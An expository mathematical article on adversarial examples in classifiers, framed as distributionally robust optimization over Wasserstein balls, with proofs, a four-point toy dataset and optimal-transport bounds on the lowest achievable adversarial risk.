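# Adversarial perturbation sets as sets of distributions, and the limits of test-time robustness

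## Background on attacked inputs and sets of distributions

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. That is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, so a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, classified the altered panda as a gibbon (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models*).

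This is a test-time attack, in which the attacker changes only the input and leaves the trained model's parameters alone. An attacker who tampers with training data acts earlier and changes the parameters that training produces, so the model may fail even on unaltered inputs.

An attacker who can alter one photograph can usually alter all of them. The model then receives data from a different distribution than its builders expected, and the attacker has some freedom to choose that distribution. Statisticians and operations researchers had a theory of decisions under an uncertain distribution long before neural networks had this problem, and much of the work on adversarial examples fits within that theory.

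Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple explanation of why such a small change is enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No single value changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with n. With 10,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum rises by 0.7. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them close to linear because such networks are easier to train. Anderson and colleagues list other explanations, including that models pick up non-robust features of their training data, and treat the question as open.

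### Risk with and without an attacker

Write x for an input, y for its correct label and θ for the model's parameters. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the model's output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training normally uses a smoother substitute, such as the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The pairs (x, y) come from an unknown population distribution P, and the risk is the expected loss under it:

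R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly because P is unknown, so ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training examples instead.

The perturbation set S(x) contains the inputs that the attacker may put in place of x. Usually it is everything within a radius ε of x, for some choice of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the panda example limits this distance. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which lets an attacker concentrate the whole permitted change on a few pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ℓ∞ as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and said that better notions of perceptual similarity were still to come. The label stays fixed under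 all of these distances, so the altered panda is still labeled a panda.

The adversarial risk is the expected loss when the attacker replaces each input by the worst member of its perturbation set:

R_adv(θ) = E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The maximum stands inside the expectation, which means that the attacker looks at each input before choosing its replacement. A defender wants the parameters that make this quantity smallest, and so arrives at the min-max formula that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of their work:

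min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. The formula is appealing because it does not depend on a particular attack method. If the adversarial risk is close to zero, hardly any permitted change does harm, however the attacker finds it.

The difficulty is computing the maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated it in one step, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how quickly the loss rises as each input value rises, and the attacker moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

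x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The projected gradient attack takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ].

Here Π is the projection onto S(x), which moves any point outside the set to the nearest point in it. Under the ℓ∞ limit this is easy to compute, because the attacker only has to reduce any change larger than ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the set. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, more than enough to get from the original image to the edge of the set.

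Adversarial training runs this attack at every training step. Each step draws a fresh batch of examples, attacks them using the current model's gradients, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily in their training runs.

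Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than attacking them, but it hardly improves robustness, because random changes tend to cancel out in a weighted sum, while changes chosen by an attacker add up. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST with ε = 0.25, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by the one-step attack, and a network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2%. Training on attacked digits reduced the error on the one-step attack to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large ε, networks trained on one-step attacks had no robustness against the projected gradient attack.

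Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried, so a better attack can only lower it. The 2017 MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits, 95.6% under a one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 projected gradient steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Mądry and colleagues also ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They granted that isolated, much worse points might exist. A fast general way to rule out such points is unlikely to exist, because Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard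 for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that set negative values to zero.

### From attacked inputs to attacked distributions

A fixed attack is a rule T that maps each input x to some T(x) in S(x) and leaves the label y unchanged. Applying T to pairs (x, y) drawn from P produces pairs that follow a new distribution Q, so the expected loss under the attack is the ordinary risk under Q. Each choice of T gives such a distribution, so the perturbation set determines a family of distributions. Describing that family requires a notion of distance between distributions.

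Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling γ is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other: it lists how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z alone follows P and z′ alone follows Q. Many plans will do the job, and some move the sand further than they need to. The Wasserstein distance of order p takes the cheapest plan, where the cost is the average p-th power of the distance moved:

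W_p(P, Q) = min over couplings γ of ( E_γ[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p).

The W∞ distance ignores averages and counts only the longest move:

W∞(P, Q) = min over couplings γ of the largest d(z, z′) that occurs under γ.

The "largest" move in W∞ excludes moves that have probability zero. For example, one pile of sand sits entirely at 0, and another has 99% of its sand at 0 and 1% at 10. The only way to turn the first into the second is to move 1% of the sand a distance of 10, so W₁ = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, W₂ = √(0.01 × 10²) = 1, and W∞ = 10. Long moves count for more as p grows, and W∞ depends only on the longest move, however little sand makes it.

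With labelled data, z is the pair (x, y), so a transport plan could in principle change an example's label, for instance from "panda" to "gibbon". Sinha and colleagues rule this out by setting the cost of moving between different labels to infinity. Probability mass can then move only between inputs that share a label, which matches an attacker who can edit images but not their true labels.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the choice of the model whose worst expected loss over a set U of distributions is smallest:

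min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ].

U is called the uncertainty set or, in much of the literature, the ambiguity set. It is often a ball, meaning all distributions within some radius of a central one. Staib and Jegelka state in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that the adversarial risk is a special case, equal to the worst expected loss over the W∞ ball of radius ε around P.

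### The centre of the set and the measure of distance

A ball centred on the population distribution P describes what an attacker can do to fresh data, which is what matters once a model is in use. Because P is unknown, in practice the ball is centred on the training distribution Pₙ, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n training examples. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, pose their problem around P and then substitute Pₙ when they solve it. Adversarial training similarly perturbs the training examples.

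A small ball around Pₙ covers attacks on the training examples. The substitution matters because a model can withstand all of those attacks and still fail on attacked inputs that were not in the training set. Staib and Jegelka point out that a larger ball can cover attacks on fresh data too. Suppose P lies within ε₁ of Pₙ, and the attacker can shift P by at most ε₂. By the triangle inequality, every distribution the attacker can reach lies within ε₁ + ε₂ of Pₙ, so a model that does well on the whole ball of that radius also does well on attacked fresh data. The ε₁ part of the radius accounts for the sample being finite, and only the ε₂ part accounts for the attack.

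How one measures distance matters at least as much, and some popular choices are useless against this kind of attacker. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the chi-square divergence compare two distributions by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the same point. For a distribution Q that gives weight qᵢ to training example i, they are

KL(Q, Pₙ) = Σ qᵢ log(n·qᵢ) and χ²(Q, Pₙ) = (1/n) Σ (n·qᵢ − 1)².

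If Q gives any probability to a point outside the training data, both are infinite. So a ball of finite radius around Pₙ, however large, contains nothing but reweightings of examples already seen. Take two training images with weight ½ each. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 costs about 0.02 in Kullback-Leibler divergence and 0.04 in chi-square. Keeping the weights and altering one pixel of one image by a millionth costs infinity in both. The altered panda is a new point, so no such ball around the training distribution contains it. (Swapping the arguments, to KL(Pₙ, Q), does let new points in. It then charges the same for a new point next to the panda as for one that looks nothing like it, so it is no description of small changes either.)

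A Wasserstein ball, by contrast, can include distributions with new inputs, because it measures change by how far probability moves between inputs. Altering one pixel by a millionth moves the distribution by at most a millionth. Reweighting can use up more of the radius, because weight taken from one image and given to another has to move the whole distance between them. If every pair of training examples is more than ε apart, the W∞ ball of radius ε contains no reweighting of them, and the only distribution it shares with a Kullback-Leibler ball around the same centre is the centre. Neither kind of set is better in general. Sinha and colleagues describe divergence balls as effective where the set of possible inputs is fixed. A clinic where familiar cases start to arrive in new proportions would be one example. Modelling an attacker who makes new inputs out of old ones requires a set that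 includes distributions with new inputs.

### Origins and a toy data set

Research on sets of distributions and research on attacked inputs developed separately until 2017. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max formulas like theirs back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Kuhn and colleagues credit the first distributionally robust problem to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973, Allen Soyster proposed dropping probabilities and guarding against the worst parameter value in a set. His idea received little attention until Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others revived it in the late 1990s. In 2013, Ben-Tal and co-authors introduced sets made of all distributions near a reference distribution. Adversarial examples came from research on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues credit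 the discovery to Christian Szegedy and co-authors, who used a slow optimization method to find them. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as robust optimization, Staib and Jegelka showed that Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization generalizes adversarial training, and Sinha and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the distance moved instead of a hard limit.

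A data set of four points on a line is small enough to attack by hand. The points −2 and −0.6 are labeled minus, the points 0.4 and 3 are labeled plus, and each point has probability 1/4. The classifier outputs plus for any number above 0 and minus otherwise. Its error is zero without an attacker.

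## The same limit on every input

An attacker can move each of the four points by at most ε = 0.5. The points −2 and 3 are too far from 0 to cross it, and −0.6 can move no higher than −0.1, where the classifier still outputs minus. Only 0.4 can cross 0. If the attacker moves it to −0.1, its label is still plus, but the classifier outputs minus. The classifier now gets one of the four points wrong, so the adversarial risk under the 0-or-1 loss is 25%.

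The W∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the same data gives the same worst-case error, 25%. The ball contains every distribution that someone could produce by moving no mass further than 0.5 and leaving the labels alone. Some members are milder than the attack above. For example, moving half of the mass at 0.4 to −0.1 and leaving the other half in place gives an error of 12.5%. No member has an error above 25%, because only the mass at 0.4, a quarter of the total, can end up on the wrong side of 0. Mass labeled minus starts at −0.6 or below and cannot pass −0.1, and the mass at 3 cannot drop below 2.5. Moving all of the mass at 0.4 to −0.1 produces the maximum error of 25%.

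The two calculations agree for practically any data and any loss. Staib and Jegelka stated this in 2017 and gave a short proof. They moved each input to the worst point within reach and noted that the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, used the same map to bound the adversarial risk from above by the worst risk in a Wasserstein ball. Both groups assumed that a worst point exists and that the map is regular enough for probability theory to handle. Later work filled these gaps, and the full proof is still short.

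### The proof in two directions

Fix the model θ and write g(x, y) for the worst loss that the attacker can cause at a single input:

g(x, y) = sup over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y), where S(x) = all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here "sup" stands for the supremum, the smallest number that no loss in S(x) exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever there is a worst point, but there may be none. A loss that climbs towards 1 as x′ nears the edge of the set, and drops to 0 at the edge itself, has supremum 1 and never reaches it. For a bounded loss, the identity is

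E_P[ g(x, y) ] = sup over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where W∞ treats points with different labels as infinitely far apart.

No distribution in the ball can exceed the left side. Take any Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε. The first step is to find a coupling γ of P and Q that moves no mass further than ε, apart from moves of probability zero. This needs an argument, because strictly speaking W∞ is a limit over couplings, and the definition guarantees only that for each n some coupling has a longest move below ε + 1/n. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, supply the missing step. One bounded, closed region (in general a compact set) holds nearly all the mass of both P and Q, so the couplings cannot lose mass to infinity as n grows. Prokhorov's theorem then says that some subsequence of them converges, and the limit is a coupling with no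 move longer than ε. Under this γ, x′ lies in S(x) and y′ = y with probability 1, so the loss at x′ is at most g(x, y). Taking averages gives

E_Q[ L(θ, x′, y′) ] = E_γ[ L(θ, x′, y′) ] ≤ E_γ[ g(x, y) ] = E_P[ g(x, y) ].

Conversely, some distributions in the ball have expected loss arbitrarily close to the left side. Choose a small δ > 0. For each (x, y), pick a point T(x, y) in S(x) where the loss is at least g(x, y) − δ. Such a point exists even when no worst point does. Suppose for now that these points can be chosen so that T is measurable, and let Q be the distribution of the random pair (T(x, y), y). The map T gives a coupling of P and Q that moves nothing further than ε, so Q lies in the ball. Its expected loss is at least E_P[ g(x, y) ] − δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the right side of the identity is at least as large as the left, and the two are equal.

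For finite p, a W_p ball of radius ε still contains every attack that a pointwise attacker can carry out. It also contains others, because a coupling whose average move is at most ε may move some mass further than ε, which a pointwise attacker cannot do.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove that a distribution Q is worst exactly when some permitted coupling sends almost every input to a point of highest loss in its own ball. Weakening the attack on one image therefore doesn't allow a stronger attack on another.

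When the centre is the training distribution Pₙ, the left side is the worst loss near each example, averaged over the n examples. Adversarial training tries to minimize this average. Operations researchers minimize the same kind of average in sample robust optimization, where they surround each observed sample with a small set and guard against the worst point in it. *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2026) treats W∞ sets, sample robust optimization and adversarial perturbations as closely connected models. It lists earlier uses of the W∞ set, including two-stage linear programs and conditional estimation, neither of which involves an attacker.

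Gradient attacks can also be described in terms of distributions. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) let the step size of the iterated sign attack shrink to zero. Up to subsequences, the steps converge to a curve along which the input moves at speed at most 1 and the loss rises as fast as that speed allows. They describe the inner maximization of adversarial training by curves of the same kind in a space of distributions. No input moves further than ε in time ε, so the distribution at that time is still in the W∞ ball.

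### Four definitions of adversarial risk

Researchers have defined adversarial risk in several ways, often without checking that the definitions agree. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares four definitions that apply to any loss and differ in what the attacker chooses.

The usual definition, R_sup(θ) = E_P[ g(x, y) ], is the left side of the identity. Under this definition, the attacker picks a replacement for each input separately.

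Alternatively, the attacker commits to one measurable map T, with a separate rule for each label, that moves no input further than ε:

R_map(θ) = sup over maps T of E_P[ L(θ, T(x, y), y) ].

The attacker may also randomize. A Markov kernel κ assigns to each (x, y) a probability distribution over the points of S(x), and the attacker draws the replacement from it:

R_kernel(θ) = sup over kernels κ of E[ L(θ, x′, y) ], with x′ drawn from κ(x, y).

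Finally, the attacker may choose a whole distribution for each label, within W∞ distance ε of that label's original distribution. The resulting risk, R_W∞(θ), is the right side of the identity.

Three inequalities follow almost at once. A map is a kernel with no randomness in it. A kernel that respects the radius produces a distribution in the W∞ ball. And no distribution in the ball beats the pointwise supremum, by the first half of the proof. Hence

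R_map ≤ R_kernel ≤ R_W∞ ≤ R_sup.

The near-worst map in the second half of the proof gives R_sup ≤ R_map, which completes the cycle of inequalities, so all four quantities are equal.

The equalities need different conditions. Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that R_kernel = R_W∞ for any measurable loss. For any coupling of P and Q, the conditional distribution of x′ given (x, y) is a kernel, so every distribution in the ball comes from some randomized attack. In 2022 they proved that R_W∞ = R_sup whenever the loss is upper semi-analytic in x, a condition met by every Borel-measurable function and so by any loss that arises in practice. They state the equality of all four values only for upper semicontinuous losses, meaning that the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of the losses along a sequence approaching it. But their proof shows that the four values also agree under the weaker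 condition, because its near-worst maps exist for every upper semi-analytic loss and are deterministic attacks within the radius. Upper semicontinuity also guarantees that a worst map exists, so the supremum is a maximum.

The 0-or-1 loss is easier because it takes only two values, so with δ = 1/2 a near-worst point is a worst point. Pydi and Jog use this to prove that a worst map exists for two classes and any Borel decision region.

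Randomizing enlarges the set of distributions the attacker can reach, but it gains the attacker nothing here. A coin flip can split the quarter of the mass at 0.4 into an eighth at −0.1 and an eighth at 0.4, which no map can do because a map sends each point to a single place. But the expected loss from the coin flip is an average of the losses at the places where the input may land, so it never exceeds the largest of them. Meunier and colleagues show that randomizing still gains nothing when the classifier is random, as long as the attacker knows its probabilities. An attacker who has to commit before seeing the classifier can benefit from randomizing.

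The error can depend on whether the ball includes its boundary. In the toy data with ε = 0.4, the point 0.4 can reach 0 exactly, where the classifier outputs minus, so the error is 25%. If the attacker must move by strictly less than 0.4, the error is zero. A fifth definition, for two-class problems, counts a point as lost if its distance to the wrong region is at most ε. This distance is an infimum, so the region may contain no point that close. With ε = 0.6, this definition counts −0.6 as lost, because its distance to the numbers above 0 is exactly 0.6, and gives an error of 50%. But a move of at most 0.6 cannot take −0.6 above 0, so the correct error is still 25%. The definitions disagree here because a quarter of the data is at the single point −0.6. Pydi and Jog show that in Euclidean space the points at distance exactly ε from a set have zero volume, so this definition agrees with the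 others when both classes have probability densities.

### An attack without a probability

The proof assumed that g has an expectation and that a measurable choice of near-worst points exists, but both assumptions need justification. Probability theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Taking a supremum over a ball combines uncountably many conditions, one for each point, and the resulting set can fall outside the Borel sets.

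Pydi and Jog construct an example in three dimensions. It starts from a known oddity: a Borel set B in the plane can have a shadow on the horizontal axis (the set of first coordinates of its points) that is not Borel. Take such a B inside the square of side 2ε around the origin, and lift it onto a half-cylinder of radius ε by sending

(x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)).

Suppose the classifier errs exactly on the lifted set A. An input (t, 0, 0) on the axis of the cylinder is at distance exactly ε from the points of the half-cylinder whose first coordinate is t, and farther than ε from all the others. An attacker with radius ε can therefore push the input into A exactly when t belongs to the shadow of B. So the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach A is not Borel, even though A is. If the data lie along the axis, the probability that an attack succeeds may be undefined.

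The problem can be fixed by enlarging the family of sets that have probabilities. The inputs from which an attacker can reach a Borel set always form an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set. For any distribution P, an analytic set lies between two Borel sets that have the same probability under P, so P can be extended to the analytic set only by giving it that probability. Because this works for every P, analytic sets are called universally measurable. The same theory also gives the near-worst map T that the proof needed, so the identity holds once P is extended to the enlarged family and the attacker's maps are measurable with respect to it.

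García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, describe a different solution: let the attacker move by strictly less than ε. The inputs less than ε away from a set form a union of open balls, which is open and therefore Borel. This changes the attacker slightly, as the toy data with ε = 0.4 showed.

These measurability problems don't affect anyone who trains a network. A training set has finitely many examples, so its adversarial risk is a finite average and needs no measure theory. On fresh data, a continuous loss on a continuous network also raises no measurability problem, because it has a worst point in every closed, bounded ball of pixel values and its worst values vary continuously with x. Pydi and Jog concede that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied research, but they report that it has led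 to incorrect proofs in theoretical work. Researchers still have to address it when they change the problem. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which replaces the hard limit with a penalty on the squared Wasserstein distance, proves that a measurable attack map exists before showing that the map produces a worst distribution.

### Patches, rotations and synonyms

The proof used the distance d only to say which replacements are permitted. Let S(x) now be any perturbation set, and define the uncertainty set through couplings:

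U_S(P) = all Q for which some coupling of P and Q has x′ in S(x) and y′ = y with probability 1.

Both directions of the proof work as before. The expected loss under a coupling that respects S is at most the expected supremum of the loss over S(x), and a measurable choice of near-worst points gives a member of U_S(P). The first direction is shorter than before because the definition now supplies the coupling and there is no limit to take. The proof still needs a measurability condition on the pairs (x, x′) that S permits.

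The same conclusion follows from a general result by Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Their interchangeability principle is a condition on a function φ(x, x′). It holds when

E_P[ sup over x′ of φ(x, x′) ] = sup over γ of E_γ[ φ(x, x′) ],

where γ runs over all joint distributions in which x follows P. Let φ(x, x′) be the loss at x′ if x′ is in S(x), and minus infinity if it is not. On the left, the supremum then runs over S(x) only. On the right, any γ that makes a forbidden change with positive probability has an expected value of minus infinity, so only the couplings that respect S count. Nothing in this argument requires S to come from a distance, or even to be symmetric.

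An adversarial patch replaces a k × k square of pixels anywhere in the image with any values the attacker chooses, so S(x) contains every image that matches x outside some such square. A limit on the size of each pixel change describes this set badly, because the patch can turn black pixels white. No norm on pixel values describes it either. Every norm ball is convex, so it contains the midpoint of any two of its members, but S(x) does not always contain such midpoints. The midpoint between an image with a patch in the top left corner and one with a patch in the bottom right has changes in both corners, which no single patch covers.

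Rotating an image by up to 30 degrees gives a much smaller set, a curve of images with one parameter. An attacker can find the worst angle by trying many angles. Pixel distances are misleading here too, since shifting a thin black line on white paper by one pixel changes some pixel values by the full range.

For word substitutions, S(x) contains the sentences made by replacing any of the words in x with listed synonyms. Texts of finite length over a fixed vocabulary are countable, so the measurability problem disappears. S(x) is also finite, so a worst sentence exists. Finding it may still be infeasible, because a 20-word sentence with five options for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion.

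The sets S(x) are balls of the same radius in some metric exactly when every S(x) contains x and S is symmetric, meaning that if the attacker can turn x into x′, it can also turn x′ into x. Both conditions are necessary because a metric is symmetric and puts every point at distance zero from itself. To see that they are sufficient, let the distance between two different inputs be 1 if the attacker can turn one into the other, and 2 otherwise. This satisfies the triangle inequality because no distance exceeds 2 and any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2. S(x) is then the ball of radius 1 around x.

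The patches above pass this test, because another patch in the same place can restore the original. A natural metric for them is the smallest number of k × k squares needed to cover all the differences between two images. A sticker with a fixed printed design fails, because a second such sticker cannot restore what the first one covered. Rotations of ideal pictures pass, but rotations of digital images fail, because turning a digital image blurs it slightly and cuts off the corners, so turning it back does not return the same pixels. Synonym lists fail if they allow a substitution but not its reverse, such as "spaniel" to "dog" but not "dog" to "spaniel".

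Even when S passes, the metric may be of little use. Staib and Jegelka's argument for covering attacks on fresh data adds the radius of the attack to the distance between Pₙ and P. In the metric with distances 1 and 2, a population with any new inputs is at least 1 away from the training distribution. Adding 1 for the attack gives a ball of radius at least 2, which contains every distribution over inputs with the right share of each label. This metric also makes every image an isolated point, so theorems for the separable spaces that Pydi and Jog work in do not apply to it directly. It is simpler to work with couplings and use the ordinary pixel distance only for questions of measurability.

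Couplings also make an attack's transport cost simpler to calculate. In *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2023) let the attacker choose the coupling instead of the distribution Q. The transport cost is then an average over that coupling, so there is no need to minimize over all the couplings that produce Q.

No choice of S can express the restriction that an attacker must add the same pattern of pixel changes to every image, for example because the pattern is a film stuck on the camera lens. Each altered image lies in its own S(x), but the attacker cannot choose a different change for each image. This attacker can therefore reach only some of the distributions in U_S(P), and the adversarial risk overstates the harm the attacker can do.

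### Labels that never change

The condition y′ = y has been part of every set so far. Meunier and colleagues build it into the cost of moving mass:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 0 if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and y′ = y, and infinity otherwise.

The average cost of a coupling is then zero if the coupling breaks neither rule, and infinite if it breaks either one with positive probability. Every transport ball with this cost, whatever its radius, is therefore the W∞ ball of radius ε with fixed labels.

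An infinite cost for changing labels also splits the problem by class. García Trillos and colleagues write the total cost as a sum with one term per label, and a term is infinite if the attacked data contain more or less of that label than the original data. This kind of attacker therefore cannot change how common each class is. Half of the toy data are minus, so half of every attacked version must be minus too.

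Under W∞, the distance assigned to a label change does not need to be infinite. If changing a label counts as a distance of κ, any κ above ε rules out label changes, because no mass may move further than ε. If κ is at most ε, the attacker can change every label without changing any input, and the toy classifier's error rises from 25% to 100%. If ε limited the average distance instead, a finite κ would let the attacker change some labels but not others.

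Keeping the label fixed is a modelling assumption that x′ has the same true label as x. Nobody would dispute this for the altered panda, but it is less clear in the toy data. If the true label is plus above 0 and minus otherwise, then 0.4 becomes a minus when it moves to −0.1. The classifier is right to output minus there, and the 25% error exists only because the point is still labelled plus under the definition. If the true boundary is at −0.3, the moved point is still a plus and the error is real. The four data points are consistent with both boundaries, so they don't determine which is correct.

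For this reason, Pydi and Jog point out, even a perfect classifier can have a positive adversarial risk. The risk can be zero only if inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog also mention definitions that avoid this result, such as the "exact-in-the-ball" risk, which compares the output at x′ with the true label at x′. Under that definition, the toy classifier makes no errors if the true boundary is at 0. But this requires knowing the true label of every input the attacker might produce, which outside of toy examples usually means asking people.

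The assumption becomes harder to defend as S(x) grows. A large enough patch covers the whole panda, a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and replacing words with near-synonyms one at a time can weaken a positive review until a reader would no longer call it positive. A designer can exclude such cases by shrinking S(x), for instance by making the permitted rotation depend on the digit. The set then depends on the label as well as the input, and the identity still holds with S(x, y) in place of S(x).

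## The lowest error any classifier can reach against a fixed limit

At ε = 0.5, the toy classifier gets 25% of the data wrong, and no other classifier does better. An adversary can move both −0.6 and 0.4 to −0.1, where any output is wrong for one of them. At ε = 0.4, the toy classifier still has an error of 25%, but moving its boundary from 0 to −0.1 reduces the error to zero. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach.

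### A game between a learner and an attacker

Suppose two classes, minus and plus, are equally common, and their inputs follow the distributions P₋ and P₊. A learner chooses a region A in which the classifier outputs plus. An attacker chooses a distribution Q₋ within W∞ distance ε of P₋ and a distribution Q₊ within W∞ distance ε of P₊. The resulting error is

r(A, Q₋, Q₊) = ½ Q₋(A) + ½ Q₊(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ is everything outside A. The learner wants this number small and the attacker wants it large.

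If the learner moves first, the attacker can tailor the attack to A. The lowest error the learner can guarantee is then the lowest adversarial risk, because the worst distributions in W∞ balls do exactly as much harm as the worst pointwise attack. If the attacker moves first, the learner knows Q₋ and Q₊ and only has to tell them apart, which is an ordinary classification problem. Knowing more cannot hurt the learner, so the error in this second game is at most the error in the first. Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that the two are equal:

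min over A of max over (Q₋, Q₊) of r = max over (Q₋, Q₊) of min over A of r.

The lowest adversarial risk equals the lowest ordinary error on the hardest pair of distributions the attacker can produce, so a learner who knew that pair in advance would do no better.

In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog also show that a best region and a hardest pair exist. Together they form a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice and neither needs to randomize. The proof uses a theory of robust hypothesis testing that Peter Huber and Volker Strassen published in 1973. In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, the equality still holds, but a best region may not exist, and the learner may only get arbitrarily close to the lowest error. The hard limit on each move matters because, as Pydi and Jog point out, an earlier result shows that no pure equilibrium exists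 when the attacker is instead penalized for moving inputs.

### Pairs of inputs that can meet

For a fixed pair Q₋ and Q₊, the lowest ordinary error depends on their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region:

TV(Q₋, Q₊) = max over A of [ Q₊(A) − Q₋(A) ].

Since Q₊(Aᶜ) = 1 − Q₊(A), the error r equals ½[1 − (Q₊(A) − Q₋(A))], and the best region brings it down to ½[1 − TV(Q₋, Q₊)]. The attacker therefore wants the two attacked distributions to overlap as much as possible, and the lowest adversarial risk is

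R* = ½ [ 1 − min over (Q₋, Q₊) of TV(Q₋, Q₊) ].

This still requires a search over distributions. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog in the same year replaced it by a transport problem between the original classes. Pair the mass of P₋ with the mass of P₊, and pay 1 for each unit of mass whose partner is more than 2ε away and nothing for the rest. The lowest cost is

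D_ε(P₋, P₊) = min over couplings of the probability that d(x, x′) > 2ε,

and the lowest adversarial risk is R* = ½[1 − D_ε(P₋, P₊)].

One half of the proof is the argument about −0.6 and 0.4. An attacker can move two inputs from different classes to their midpoint if they are at most 2ε apart, and any classifier is wrong about one of them there. The optimal coupling puts a share 1 − D_ε of each class into such pairs, so the error is at least half of that share. The attacker can force this error even by moving before the classifier is chosen, because sending each of these pairs to its midpoint makes the attacked distributions coincide on a share 1 − D_ε of their mass.

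For the other half, the learner needs a classifier that reaches this error. Write A^r for the set of points within distance r of A. Strassen's theorem, a duality result for this kind of transport cost, gives

D_ε(P₋, P₊) = sup over closed sets A of [ P₊(A) − P₋(A^2ε) ].

Suppose the classifier outputs plus on A^ε. An attacker cannot push a plus input that starts in A out of A^ε, and can push a minus input into A^ε only if it starts in A^2ε. The adversarial risk is therefore at most ½[1 − P₊(A) + P₋(A^2ε)], and a good choice of A brings this bound arbitrarily close to ½[1 − D_ε]. The attacker can force a risk of at least ½[1 − D_ε] when moving first, and the learner can approach that value when moving first. This also proves the minimax theorem for equally common classes.

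On the toy data, each class has two points, so the transport problem is a matching problem. Below ε = 0.5, no minus point can meet a plus point, and the lowest error is zero. From 0.5 to just below 1.8, only one pair can meet without using a point twice, and the lowest error is 25%. At 1.8, the pairs (−2, 0.4) and (−0.6, 3) can both meet, and the lowest error is 50%, the same as guessing. The best boundary also depends on ε. At ε = 1.7, a boundary at 1.2 gets only the point 0.4 wrong, while the original boundary at 0 gets half the data wrong.

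The midpoint argument needs a space with midpoints. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this requirement by checking whether the perturbation sets S(x) and S(x′) share a member, so their formula also covers patches and synonym lists. The formula requires only that the sets are closed and non-empty and satisfy a continuity condition. If the learner must choose from a restricted family of classifiers, such as networks of a certain size, the formula gives a lower bound on the error that the family may not reach.

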